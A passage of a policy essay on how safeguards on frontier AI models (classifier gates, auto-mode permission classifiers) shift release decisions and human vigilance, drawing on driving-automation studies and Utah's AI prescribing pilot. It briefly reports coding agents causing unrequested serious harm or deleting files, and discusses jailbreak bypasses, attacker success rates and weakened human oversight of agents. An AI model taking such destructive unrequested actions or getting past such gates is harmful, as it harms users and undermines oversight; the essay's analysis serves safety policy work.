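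Anthropic might have released the model anyway, with the gate only making it safer, but its statement before the launch isn't evidence of that. Hall, writing for 9to5Mac before the launch, quotes the company as expecting to bring Mythos-class models to all its customers "in the coming weeks", but in the same sentence it said it was making swift progress on safeguards, so the release it was planning was a gated one. Nolan notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before the launch, which gave it a reason to show off its best product but also a reason to avoid a disaster.

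Competition is a better argument for this view. If rivals were about to offer the same abilities without safeguards, a gated Fable 5 would have added little danger and might have set a useful example. But rivals' plans depend partly on what Anthropic does. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that being the leading company "also accelerates the field". If the launch of Fable 5 led other developers to hurry, it helped create the competition that seems to excuse it.

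The November pause fits best with the view that the gate slows releases. Anthropic had models to sell and did not release them because their classifiers fell short. But the gate slowed their release only if Anthropic would have gone ahead without it. If Anthropic would have kept every Mythos-class model restricted for as long as it lacked good classifiers, the pause only returned it to where it would have been without a gate. How much the gate slows releases also depends on Anthropic's judgement, because the company sets the standard and decides when its classifiers have met it.

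The effect on total harm depends heavily on which of these explanations is correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ungated public release causes 100 units of expected harm a month, that today's gate reduces this to 10, and that the gate brings the release forward by three months. Those three months add 30 units of harm. If the company would otherwise have released the model three months later without a gate, the gate prevents 90 units a month from then on, which offsets the added harm in ten days. If the company would otherwise have released it three months later with an equally good gate, only the good the model did in those three months can offset the 30 units.

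| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The gate brought the release forward | Internal plans in which the launch moved earlier after the classifiers passed their tests |
| The release was coming anyway | A launch date that stayed the same whatever the tests found, or launches that closely followed those of rivals |
| The gate acted as a brake | Finished models that the company had planned to sell, with or without a gate, and then held back because the classifiers failed |

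Most of this evidence would be in company records. A regulator could ask for the planned release dates before and after each round of classifier tests, and for any change to the pass mark. Outsiders can still learn from how a company behaves when its classifiers do badly. Anthropic held models back in November when its classifiers did badly, which counts against the idea that it sets a date and releases regardless of the results.

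The gate probably brought the June release forward. Anthropic had named safeguards as the condition for release in April, launched once it judged that condition met, and later said that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In November, the same condition held releases back. A developer that releases when its gate is good enough will speed up when its classifiers improve faster than its models, and slow down when the classifiers fall behind.

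None of this shows how much harm either decision caused or prevented. On 12 June, when Fable 5 had been public for three days, Anthropic said that nobody had told it of a worrying jailbreak that led to a harmful result.

### Safeguards as a condition of release

Many companies have adopted a rule of this kind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. If a model crosses a threshold, the company can go ahead once it has stronger safeguards in place.

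Such a policy is meant to let a company do more as its safeguards improve, so releasing a stronger model after improving its classifiers is not in itself a sign of carelessness. The effect on total risk depends on what the policy limits. Suppose it caps total risk at 10 units and each unit of use carries 1 unit of risk. A gate that halves the risk per use lets the company double its use from 10 units to 20 while total risk stays at 10. If the company always expands to the cap, the added use offsets exactly 100 per cent of the gate's reduction in risk, which is Wilde's risk homeostasis produced by a written rule. If the policy limits only the risk per use, total risk can keep growing with the number of customers.

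In practice, the limits are looser than a numerical cap. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applies version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which allows the company to find that a model has crossed a threshold but that its safeguards keep the risk low. Because "low" has no fixed value, risk can rise from one model to the next and still count as low. Anthropic reports that risk has risen in this way.

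The written policy also had less effect in 2026 than one might expect. Anthropic says in a footnote to the Mythos Preview system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. Mythos 5 was in the lower of the two hacking tiers in a second company framework, and Anthropic says it chose to add the classifiers because the test results were so strong. The year's best-known act of restraint and the promise of safeguards that ended it were therefore both voluntary, and no one could have predicted them from the policy alone.

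Some policies also let a developer loosen its safeguards when a competitor moves first. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026) says that the policy Anthropic introduced in February essentially permits it to release models it has classified as dangerous if competitors have already released comparably risky ones. This is a news digest's paraphrase, so the exact conditions may be narrower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) has a similar clause with more conditions. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer.

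Such clauses are reasonable in that withholding a model protects few people if an equally dangerous one is already public. But the company that wants to release its model also decides whether the rival's is comparable, and a small error in its own favour gives the next company a riskier model to match. These clauses also make a gate's effect depend on the least careful developer. A company might hold back a model for a year because its classifiers are inadequate, then release it with the same classifiers because a competitor has released a comparable model without any.

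### OpenAI's releases

OpenAI has used similar gates. Axios reports that OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking abilities only to vetted security researchers and government and corporate partners. Later in 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra under a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, the highest on its scale. The 2025 version of its framework requires adequate safeguards before release for models rated "High", the level below, and also during development for models rated "Critical".

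The rating describes what the model can do without safeguards. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards off and nobody defending the network, had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. A release at this level relies very heavily on the gate, because if the safeguards failed broadly, the public would have the abilities the rating describes.

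OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated at its top level of danger, months after Anthropic had withheld a model that its own framework placed in the lower tier. This doesn't necessarily show that OpenAI is the bolder company, because the two define their levels differently and defenders had used those months to patch flaws. Both companies have released models to selected partners first, slowed some releases and paused some training, though Axios points out that neither has stopped.

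In June, Anthropic predicted that rivals would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and OpenAI had a very strong model, GPT-6 Astra, within about six. Without Anthropic's gate, an attempt to keep such abilities from the public indefinitely would probably have failed unless OpenAI had joined in. But the gate on Fable 5 still looks like the reason the public got a Mythos-class model as early as the summer of 2026.

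All these releases relied on classifiers, trained refusals and trusted access. No developer has yet released a frontier model with a removable module, such as those in the GRAM experiments, and the response to one could be quite different. Anthropic was able to retrain a classifier and bring Fable 5 back in 19 days, and to narrow the blocking when customers complained. It could not have adjusted a removed module so quickly. But removal might persuade a developer to publish a model's weights, a step that no classifier could make safe.

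## Check whether people watch less closely

A capability gate covers a few dangerous fields, so somebody still has to check the rest of the model's work. If people check less carefully because the model has a gate, they will miss more of its mistakes outside those fields.

Suppose a gate cuts dangerous mistakes by a share *g*, while the share that reviewers catch falls from *c* to *d*. The harm that gets past both is then

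(1 − *g*) × (1 − *d*)/(1 − *c*)

times what it was. Take a gate that cuts mistakes by 80 per cent. If reviewers used to catch half of the mistakes and now catch a tenth, harm still falls to 36 per cent of its old level. But if they used to catch 90 per cent and now catch a tenth, harm rises by 80 per cent. Weaker checking therefore matters most where people were checking well. For mistakes outside the gate's fields, *g* is zero and any loss of attention simply adds harm.

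### What drivers do when the car steers

Partial driving automation is the best-measured parallel. The car stays in its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when the system can't handle a situation.

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, ten volunteers drove a Volvo S90 with such a system, called Pilot Assist. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, summarised the results in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. After a month, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

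In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) reanalysed that group (A) and added two more. They measured how much of the time drivers used their eyes and hands for something other than driving, such as eating or using a phone.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
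| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Drivers in groups A and B at first watched the road more closely with the automation on than with it off, but within a month they were watching it less. Time with both hands off the wheel rose from 0.5 to 6.2 per cent in group A, while drivers in group B almost never let go.

The size of the change is very uncertain because, on the motorways that the researchers analysed, group A used Pilot Assist for only about an hour in the second fortnight, and group B for about 36 minutes.

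*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot. The system reminds drivers to hold the wheel, gives louder warnings if they don't respond, and finally slows the car and locks them out of Autopilot. By the fourth week, drivers triggered 26 per cent more first reminders per mile than in the first week, but 64 per cent fewer louder warnings. Around those first reminders, the share of time they had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the louder warnings began.

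That is partly good news, since it means people respond to a safeguard that has consequences. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, although one driver caused 12 of the 16 lockouts.

A much larger study found no decline in attention. In *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018), 120 people borrowed cars for four weeks and drove 70,384 miles with both steering and speed automated. They did other things about as often with the automation on as off, and looked away from the road for about as long. When the car alerted them to take the wheel and their hands were off it, they reacted in 0.94 seconds on average.

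This result deserves weight, but it doesn't rule out the pattern in the Volvo trials. The most common "non-driving tasks" were talking to a passenger and checking the instrument panel, which could hide a change in riskier tasks. The main comparison for distraction was between automation on and off, not between early and late weeks. Some drivers also said the automated steering hadn't worked as they expected, which would keep most people alert.

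Drivers' experience with automation may explain some of the disagreement. In tests for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, automation at first increased drivers' mental workload, which suggests they were paying more attention. After six to eight weeks of practice, their workload fell when they used automation on the simpler road.

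Drivers also choose when to switch automation on. If they use it only on easy roads, where they would look away anyway, a comparison with manual driving exaggerates its effect on attention.

### Why people stop checking

Complacency, in this research, means paying less attention because a system has kept working, and it can be sensible. Suppose an AI agent takes one dangerous action in every 10,000, and a person needs five seconds to check each action. Even someone who never missed a dangerous action would spend nearly 14 hours checking to find one. Most people would rather spend that time on something else, which is reasonable if the dangerous action would only lose them an afternoon's work. If it would leak other people's medical records, they may still skip the checks to save themselves time, and the harm would fall on strangers.

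Failures also remind people to pay attention, so a system that fails less often gives its users fewer reasons to watch it. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports interviews with users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which also needs supervision. One had seen the car behave unpredictably at familiar junctions and said they never fully trusted it. Another had to relearn what it could do after every software update. These are a few people's self-reports, but they fit the rest of the evidence.

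### How people supervise AI agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026 it asked permission before each action by default, though users could set it to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of them, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent.

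But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong.

That interpretation is plausible but generous. A person who approves each action has little need to interrupt, so some of the increase comes from the setting. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). These interruptions show that people were following the work, but not that they would notice a dangerous command.

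A fall in intervention can also mean that the agent has improved and needs less correcting. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions dropped from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Safety depends on the share of remaining mistakes that people catch, which can't be measured from usage data.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

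A classifier caught 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. People approved 800 of those 937 and blocked only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have caught 943.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. They also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. Real users don't seem to do much better, though, since they approve 97 per cent of permission requests, up from the 93 per cent Anthropic reported in an earlier engineering post. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate isn't itself a mistake, but it makes approval a habit.

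In August Anthropic made the classifier, called auto mode, the default for individual and team plans, in place of permission requests. In October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. Here a safeguard clearly reduced human review, as Anthropic intended. Auto mode is not a capability gate in the usual sense, though, because it looks for destructive or unauthorised actions by the agent instead of closing off a field such as virology.

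### When less review is safer

The case for this change is strong. On the test commands, human review let through 86 per cent and the classifier 11 per cent, so use would have to grow nearly eightfold before the number of dangerous commands getting through exceeded its old level. Business teams using auto mode produced about 25 per cent more batches of code changes. If that is a fair measure of the growth in use, the number of dangerous commands getting through would be about 16 per cent of its old level.

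Removing pointless requests may also save people's attention for decisions that need it. The same users who reject 3 per cent of permission requests reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Plans come up less often and are easier to judge than a single line of code. If people catch three times as many dangerous commands early in a session as after 50 requests, asking them less often might improve each check.

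Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and cautious companies may have chosen differently from careless ones.

The evidence is weaker on what people do with the freed attention. In the Volvo trials, much of it went to phones and food. A user who no longer has to approve commands may study the agent's plan or leave the agent unattended.

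Averages can mislead here too. An engineer who used to catch 95 per cent of dangerous commands would let through more than twice as many as before if they relied on the classifier alone. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Companies can reduce review for many people at once. Garner Health, a health company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, so any blind spot in the classifier now affects all of them. A developer can partly compensate by monitoring more closely itself, as Anthropic did when it began keeping Fable 5 traffic for 30 days.

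### Trust from experience and trust from a label

People may stop checking a system because it has worked well for them or because somebody has told them it is safe. Experience can mislead them when failures are rare, but they can correct their impression after a visible failure. A safety label can make people less careful before they have any evidence.

The Volvo trials came close to testing this. Researchers emphasised the system's limits when training groups A and B, and its benefits when training group C. From the first fortnight, drivers in group C were distracted for nearly a third of the time they used Pilot Assist, about twice as much as when they drove manually. But group C also drove about twice as many hours, and its cars had a later software update that made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*,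 Reagan says the team couldn't be sure whether the software explained the differences between groups.

Names and advertising may have a similar effect. Streetsblog California (2022) describes an IIHS survey in which owners of cars with Super Cruise or Autopilot were more likely to take their hands off the wheel or eyes off the road than owners of cars with ProPILOT. The researchers pointed to television advertisements that showed Super Cruise drivers clapping along to a song, and to the name Autopilot, which suggests more than the system can do. But the systems also differ in design. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so the survey can't separate the effects of names and advertising from those of the systems themselves.

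Design can also encourage people to stay involved. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners whose cars let them steer a little without switching the system off were 40 to 48 per cent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a capability gate on how closely people watch a model. An experiment could do so by giving everyone the same model, telling a random half that it has a strong safeguard, and counting how many planted mistakes each half catches. If the uninformed half caught 13.6 per cent of the mistakes, the experiment would need about 1,250 people in each half to detect a fall to 10 per cent in the informed half with reasonable reliability.

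Ordinary customers rarely test a gate, so their trust in it probably comes mostly from labels. Someone who uses Fable 5 for invoices all year learns how well it handles invoices and almost nothing about its virology classifier. They have to rely mainly on the developer's assurance about the classifier, and they may wrongly assume that it covers invoices too. Gating could also make customers watch the model more closely, if a blocked request reminds them that it is dangerous.

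### Utah's AI prescriptions

Review can also shrink according to a plan, which at least makes the assumptions visible. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients. Physicians review its work in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription. For the next 400, a physician reviews decisions after the AI makes them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

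A simple formula shows what a clean record at each stage would prove. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If there are no serious errors in 100 cases, a true rate of up to 3 per cent is still plausible, and the limit falls to 0.6 per cent if there are none in 500. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate may be far below these limits.

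At a serious-error rate of 3 per cent, the next 400 patients would suffer about 12 serious errors. A clean first stage can therefore justify moving the physician's check to after the decision only if the physician can usually correct an error before it does lasting harm. That is a reasonable assumption for a cream that irritates the skin, but not for a drug that can kill with the first dose.

After 500 cases without a serious error, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as six per 1,000 patients. If physicians then checked only a tenth of decisions, they would see about one error in ten. They would eventually notice a large deterioration, but the checks would do little for the patients affected by the other nine errors. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 cases without a serious error.

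The rule also assumes that the reviewer notices every serious error. If physicians notice only half, 100 reviews count as 50 and the limit doubles to 6 per cent. If they missed as large a share as Anthropic's coding testers did, the limit would be about 22 per cent. Physicians are surely better than that at judging acne prescriptions, but a long run of correct ones might make them less attentive too. Planting a few known errors among the prescriptions would show how many they catch.

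Some errors also appear only after a review has ended. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10 per cent. In a letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that patients who keep renewing without a proper assessment may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. Checking the first 250 renewals would not rule this out, even if they all looked correct. The board also complained that the state hadn't consulted it. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

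The contract for the acne pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), addresses some other ways oversight can weaken. It lasts 12 months. It also forbids advertising that implies the state's endorsement, so patients have less reason to mistake permission for endorsement. Nolla cannot disclaim liability for harm that the AI's output causes, which gives the company a reason to keep monitoring the AI after its customers stop, much as a bank's insurer has a reason to monitor the bank when depositors no longer do. Every party must consent in writing to changes to the safety protocol.

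A clean record applies only to the system and patients that produced it. If Nolla replaced the underlying model after the 500th patient, the count would have to start again, just as the Tesla driver had to relearn the car after each update. The rule of three also requires past cases to be a fair sample of future ones, which is a problem for a capability gate. Attackers look for the requests that get through, so 500 harmless sessions with ordinary customers are almost no evidence that the gate would stop someone who spends a week trying to break it.

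## Write release rules that allow for the response

Regulators and company safety teams usually have to judge a gated model before it has much of a track record. A short calculation shows which facts they need most.

### A worked assessment

The numbers in this example are invented. A model sold to the public causes 10 units of expected harm a month. Misuse in one dangerous field, such as hacking, accounts for 8 of them, and everything else, from fraud to coding agents that delete the wrong files, accounts for 2. The developer adds a gate that cuts harm in the dangerous field by 90 per cent.

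If nobody changes their behaviour, monthly harm falls from 10 units to 2.8 (0.8 + 2). If use of the model then quadruples, harm rises to 11.2 units, more than before the gate. Harm returns to 10 units when use reaches about 3.6 times its original level (10/2.8).

The developer's 90 per cent figure may be wrong. Bengio and colleagues warn that the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world has important gaps, partly because companies build and release models too quickly for anyone to test the safeguards under realistic conditions. The table shows how the result changes with the gate's true effectiveness.

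| True cut in the gated field | Harm at constant use | Break-even growth in use | Harm at four times the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.0 | 1.7 times | 24.0 |
| 70% | 4.4 | 2.3 times | 17.6 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 3.6 times | 11.2 |
| 99% | 2.1 | 4.8 times | 8.3 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 5 times | 8.0 |

Improving a weak gate from 50 to 90 per cent more than doubles the growth in use that it can offset. But even a perfect gate leaves the 2 units of other harm, which become 10 if use grows to five times its original level. If the developer kept the 90 per cent gate and halved the other harms, the break-even growth would be 5.6 times, higher than with a perfect gate alone.

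Growth in use usually decides the result because it is the hardest input to estimate. A gate's effectiveness must be between 0 and 100 per cent, but use can grow by any factor. For example, access to Anthropic's Mythos-class models went from about 200 organisations to hundreds of millions of people within days.

The two kinds of harm can grow at different rates, though. If would-be attackers double their use while ordinary customers quadruple theirs, harm is 2 × 0.8 + 4 × 2, or 9.6 units, slightly less than before the gate. An assessor therefore needs to forecast each kind of harm separately.

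### Forecast the growth in use

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a gated model, it should include a forecast of how many people will use the model over the next year, what permissions they will give it and how much of its work they will leave unsupervised. It should also include the same forecast for whatever the developer would release without the gate. The difference between the two forecasts is the response to the gate that the developer expects.

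Making the forecast takes little extra work, because a company already has to predict demand when it buys computing capacity. Honesty is the bigger problem, since a company that is about to sell shares has a reason to promise investors fast growth while telling a regulator to expect slow growth. The regulator can ask for the forecast the company used to buy capacity, and can require a new assessment once use exceeds that forecast.

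The forecast for a release without the gate is harder to check, because that release will never happen. The best evidence is probably the launch plans the company wrote before it tested the gate.

### Credit the gate only for the hazard it covers

If the developer in the example mistakes the 90 per cent for a cut in all harm, it will expect 1 unit of harm a month instead of 2.8. It will also think that use can grow tenfold before the growth cancels the gate's benefit, but tenfold growth would produce 28 units a month. To prevent this mistake, the safety case should list each hazard separately and subtract the gate's effect only from the hazards it reduces.

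This requires more measurement, and some of the estimates will be little better than guesses, since there is no common unit for comparing the harm from fraud, lost files and engineered viruses. A developer could also define the hazard in a way that makes the gate look nearly perfect, for example by counting as "hacking" only what the classifier recognises. It is safer to define the hazard by the harm, such as a break-in at a hospital, however the attacker worded the request.

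### Require separate grounds for dropping another safeguard

A coding agent's changes to live systems still need review, even with a good hacking classifier. If people in the example supervise the model less closely and the other harms rise from 2 units to 3, the break-even growth falls from 3.6 times to 2.6. It would fall by the same amount if the gate's true effectiveness dropped from 90 to about 78 per cent.

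A company that wants to drop a check should therefore show that something else catches the same mistakes. Anthropic did this when it compared its auto-mode classifier with human reviewers on the same dangerous commands. This rule may keep some useless checks in place longer, which can make people less attentive.

The rule is most likely to fail without anyone deciding to abandon it. Customers can gradually stop reading the model's output without anyone noticing, whereas a company has to decide to stop keeping records. Occasionally planting known mistakes in the output would show whether customers are still reading it.

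### Release in stages

A developer can limit how many people use a new model, or what the model may do for them. Limiting users helps most against misuse, because the developer can check who they are. Limiting permissions helps most against accidents. For instance, a developer might let a coding agent propose changes to a hospital's database but not make them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, already includes staged access. Its examples of safety measures include giving vetted users access first, expanding access gradually as monitoring results come in, and initially withholding a model's weights.

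If the gate in the worked example turns out to be 50 per cent effective, three months at four times the old use would cause 72 units of harm, while three months at one and a half times would cause 27. If the gate works as well as the developer hoped, the limit still prevents 21 units of harm, but customers lose a lot of useful work.

That loss is worth accepting mainly if the developer learns something from the delay, so each stage should end when the developer has the evidence it needs, not on a fixed date. But early users are usually vetted and friendly. Their use will reveal accidents and harmless requests that the gate wrongly blocks, but it will show very little about attackers. Commercial pressure could also lead the developer to treat the stages as a formality.

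A permanent limit on use, by contrast, would restrain the developer of a gated model, as capital requirements do insured banks and building limits do construction behind levees. Trammell suggests pairing safety work with a cap on capability or deployment, so that a developer cannot respond to better safeguards by expanding.

Trammell's other suggestions are about which safety work to choose. Other things being equal, he prefers work that makes a moderately capable system that would be released anyway safer, without making it much safer to release a powerful system that the developer is holding back. A gate built so that a withheld model can be released does the opposite. He also favours measures that people will take a long time to exploit, and measures that work better than people think. In the extreme case, researchers would make a system safer in secret, but he doubts this is practical,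 because a developer presumably has to know about an improvement to use it.

### Let outsiders test the gate

A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to choose tests that its gate will pass. Outside testers can check the developer's results, especially if they can compare the gated model with an ungated version. Companies that sign the EU code agree to give independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Normally, they also may not delay publishing the findings by more than 30 business days.

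Test results mean little unless readers know how much effort the testers made. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who could make ten attempts got past models' defences against malicious instructions about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each had about a 7 per cent chance of success. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its defences stopped about 93 per cent of attempts, although they stopped about half of the attackers who kept trying. The estimate of a gate's effectiveness should be the share of determined attackers who fail, and testers should state how many hours they spent.

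This would also make it easier to reconcile conflicting assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that Fable 5's safeguards, both old and new, were extraordinarily strong. The UK AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Both findings can be true, because a skilled team may still be able to break a gate that is much stronger than its predecessors.

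Outside testing takes money and time, and it gives more people access to the ungated model. Outside testers may also lack the power to act on what they find. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticises Amodei for comparing independent monitors at Anthropic to bank regulators. He argues that bank regulators matter because the government can impose serious penalties. A monitor whose access depends on the company's goodwill can complain but cannot stop a release.

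Testing the model alone also can't show how the developer responds to the gate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is about assessing companies' safety and security practices, which is closer to what is needed here. An auditor who can read internal plans could see whether the launch date moved when the classifiers passed their tests, or whether managers lowered the pass mark when the classifiers failed.

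### Decide in advance when to withdraw

Once a model is popular, customers, investors and staff will hope the company doesn't withdraw it, so it is easier to set the conditions for withdrawal before launch. In June 2026 there was no agreed scale of severity, and Fable 5 went offline over a bypass that appears to have been minor.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a bypass on four criteria:

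- *Capability gain* is how far the bypass takes a user beyond what other available tools can do.
- *Breadth* is how many different kinds of attack it makes possible.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little skill and effort it takes to turn the bypass into an attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily other people can get hold of the technique.

If Anthropic's tests were right, the June bypass would score low on capability gain, because much weaker models could do the same things. Judging bypasses by capability gain is better than treating every one as a failure of the whole gate.

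However, the draft leaves out exposure, so a bypass gets the same score whether 200 organisations or 200 million people can use the model, although discoverability captures a little of the difference. The draft also has no published score at which a company must withdraw a model. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe bypasses, such as one that someone is using to cripple a power grid, immediately after confirming the severity.

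Better triggers would combine the severity of a bypass with the number of people who could use it, and would also include growth in use beyond the forecast. The response could then escalate gradually. The developer might first send all requests in the affected field to a weaker model, then restrict permissions, and withdraw the model only if those steps failed.

Triggers should also account for how much harmless material the gate blocks. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably innocent, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier still reaches nothing dangerous. When a developer narrows this margin to please customers, as Anthropic later did, a bypass of the same size may reach more harmful material.

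Withdrawal disrupts customers who have built their work around a model. A harsh trigger for withdrawal might also discourage people from reporting bypasses. After the June shutdown, the next team to find one might hesitate to report it, particularly if its own company sells the model. A company that scores bypasses in its own product will be tempted to score them leniently, so outsiders should be able to challenge the score.

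### How to detect the response after release

Incident counts alone cannot show how people responded to a gate. If incidents fall from 100 a month to 60, the gate could be mediocre, or it could be good but partly offset by growing use. A developer needs data on exposure to tell which, so it should keep monthly figures for users, tasks, permissions, hours of unattended work and the share of output that people check.

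The EU code suggests several ways to gather such information, including logs that protect users' privacy, rewards for people who find flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of how people are using a model.

The developer should also track harms that the gate does not target, such as fraud and lost data, starting before launch to have a baseline. Similarly, clinics that prescribe PrEP to prevent HIV also test patients for other infections. Many of these AI harms will be hard to track because they happen to people who have no account with the developer and may not know that an AI was involved.

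A developer can test whether a gate caused a change in behaviour by giving it to some customers earlier than others. If the developer launches a new model and a new gate together, it cannot separate their effects. But it can add an improved classifier to a model that people already use, choose at random which business customers get it first, and tell them about it. For a few weeks, the two groups differ only in whether they have the classifier and what they know about it.

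This design works better for common behaviour than for rare disasters. With about 2,400 customers in each group, a developer could reliably detect a rise from 40 to 44 per cent in the share who let an agent run without approval. If a serious incident hit one customer in 10,000 each month, the developer would expect only about one incident every two months across both groups, too few to compare them. Another drawback is that half of the customers keep the weaker classifier for longer.

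Comparing customers cannot show how the developer itself responded, since they all have the same developer. It also cannot show whether rivals hurried. Published predictions can help. Before launch, the developer would state how many users and incidents it expects after six months, and when it plans to release its next model. Outsiders could then compare the predictions with what happened.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project did something similar with Amodei's November announcements. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, predicted that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research would continue. This prediction is hard to check because nobody will see what would have happened without the delay. A prediction of the number of users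 in June is much easier to check, though a company can still make it useless by giving a very wide range.

### What existing rules require

None of the main laws and proposals clearly requires anyone to estimate how a safeguard will change a model's release or use, though the EU's rules come closest.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have extra duties because these models could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Commission can also impose these duties on developers of other models, based partly on how many users the models have.

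The code of practice is a voluntary way to meet those duties. The Future of Life Institute's text lists the number of users, the release strategy and the level of human oversight as possible sources of risk. Developers that sign the code must describe how they expect people to use a model and explain their assumptions. They must also state when their argument for the model's safety would no longer hold, and update their report if the model's use changes materially. Under one of the code's opening principles, developers should also extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify risks.

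This covers most of what a forecast needs, but it leaves out a comparison of expected use with and without the safeguard. The code does require developers to compare the risk of the model with its safeguards to the risk of the model at its full capability. But a developer could satisfy that requirement while assuming that use is the same in both cases, a mistake that risk compensation makes dangerous. The EU could fix this by adding one sentence to the part on expected use.

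The code also requires developers to define levels of risk in terms of what a model can do. Adding estimates of harm is optional, so a model can gain ten times as many users without moving to a higher level. The EU's AI Office may see the report too late to influence a launch, because a developer can submit it on the day the model goes on sale and sometimes up to 15 business days later.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies on disclosure. A California Assembly committee's analysis calls its approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the law's main duties. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, along with reports on each model's capabilities, intended uses, risk assessments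 and safeguards.

A model's intended use is the kind of work it is meant for, such as writing software, not how much it will be used. The duties on the firm's list don't include predicting how a safeguard will affect adoption. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) judges the law foundational but limited. Still, the published reports could help outsiders spot a company that keeps describing the same safeguards while its model spreads to riskier work.

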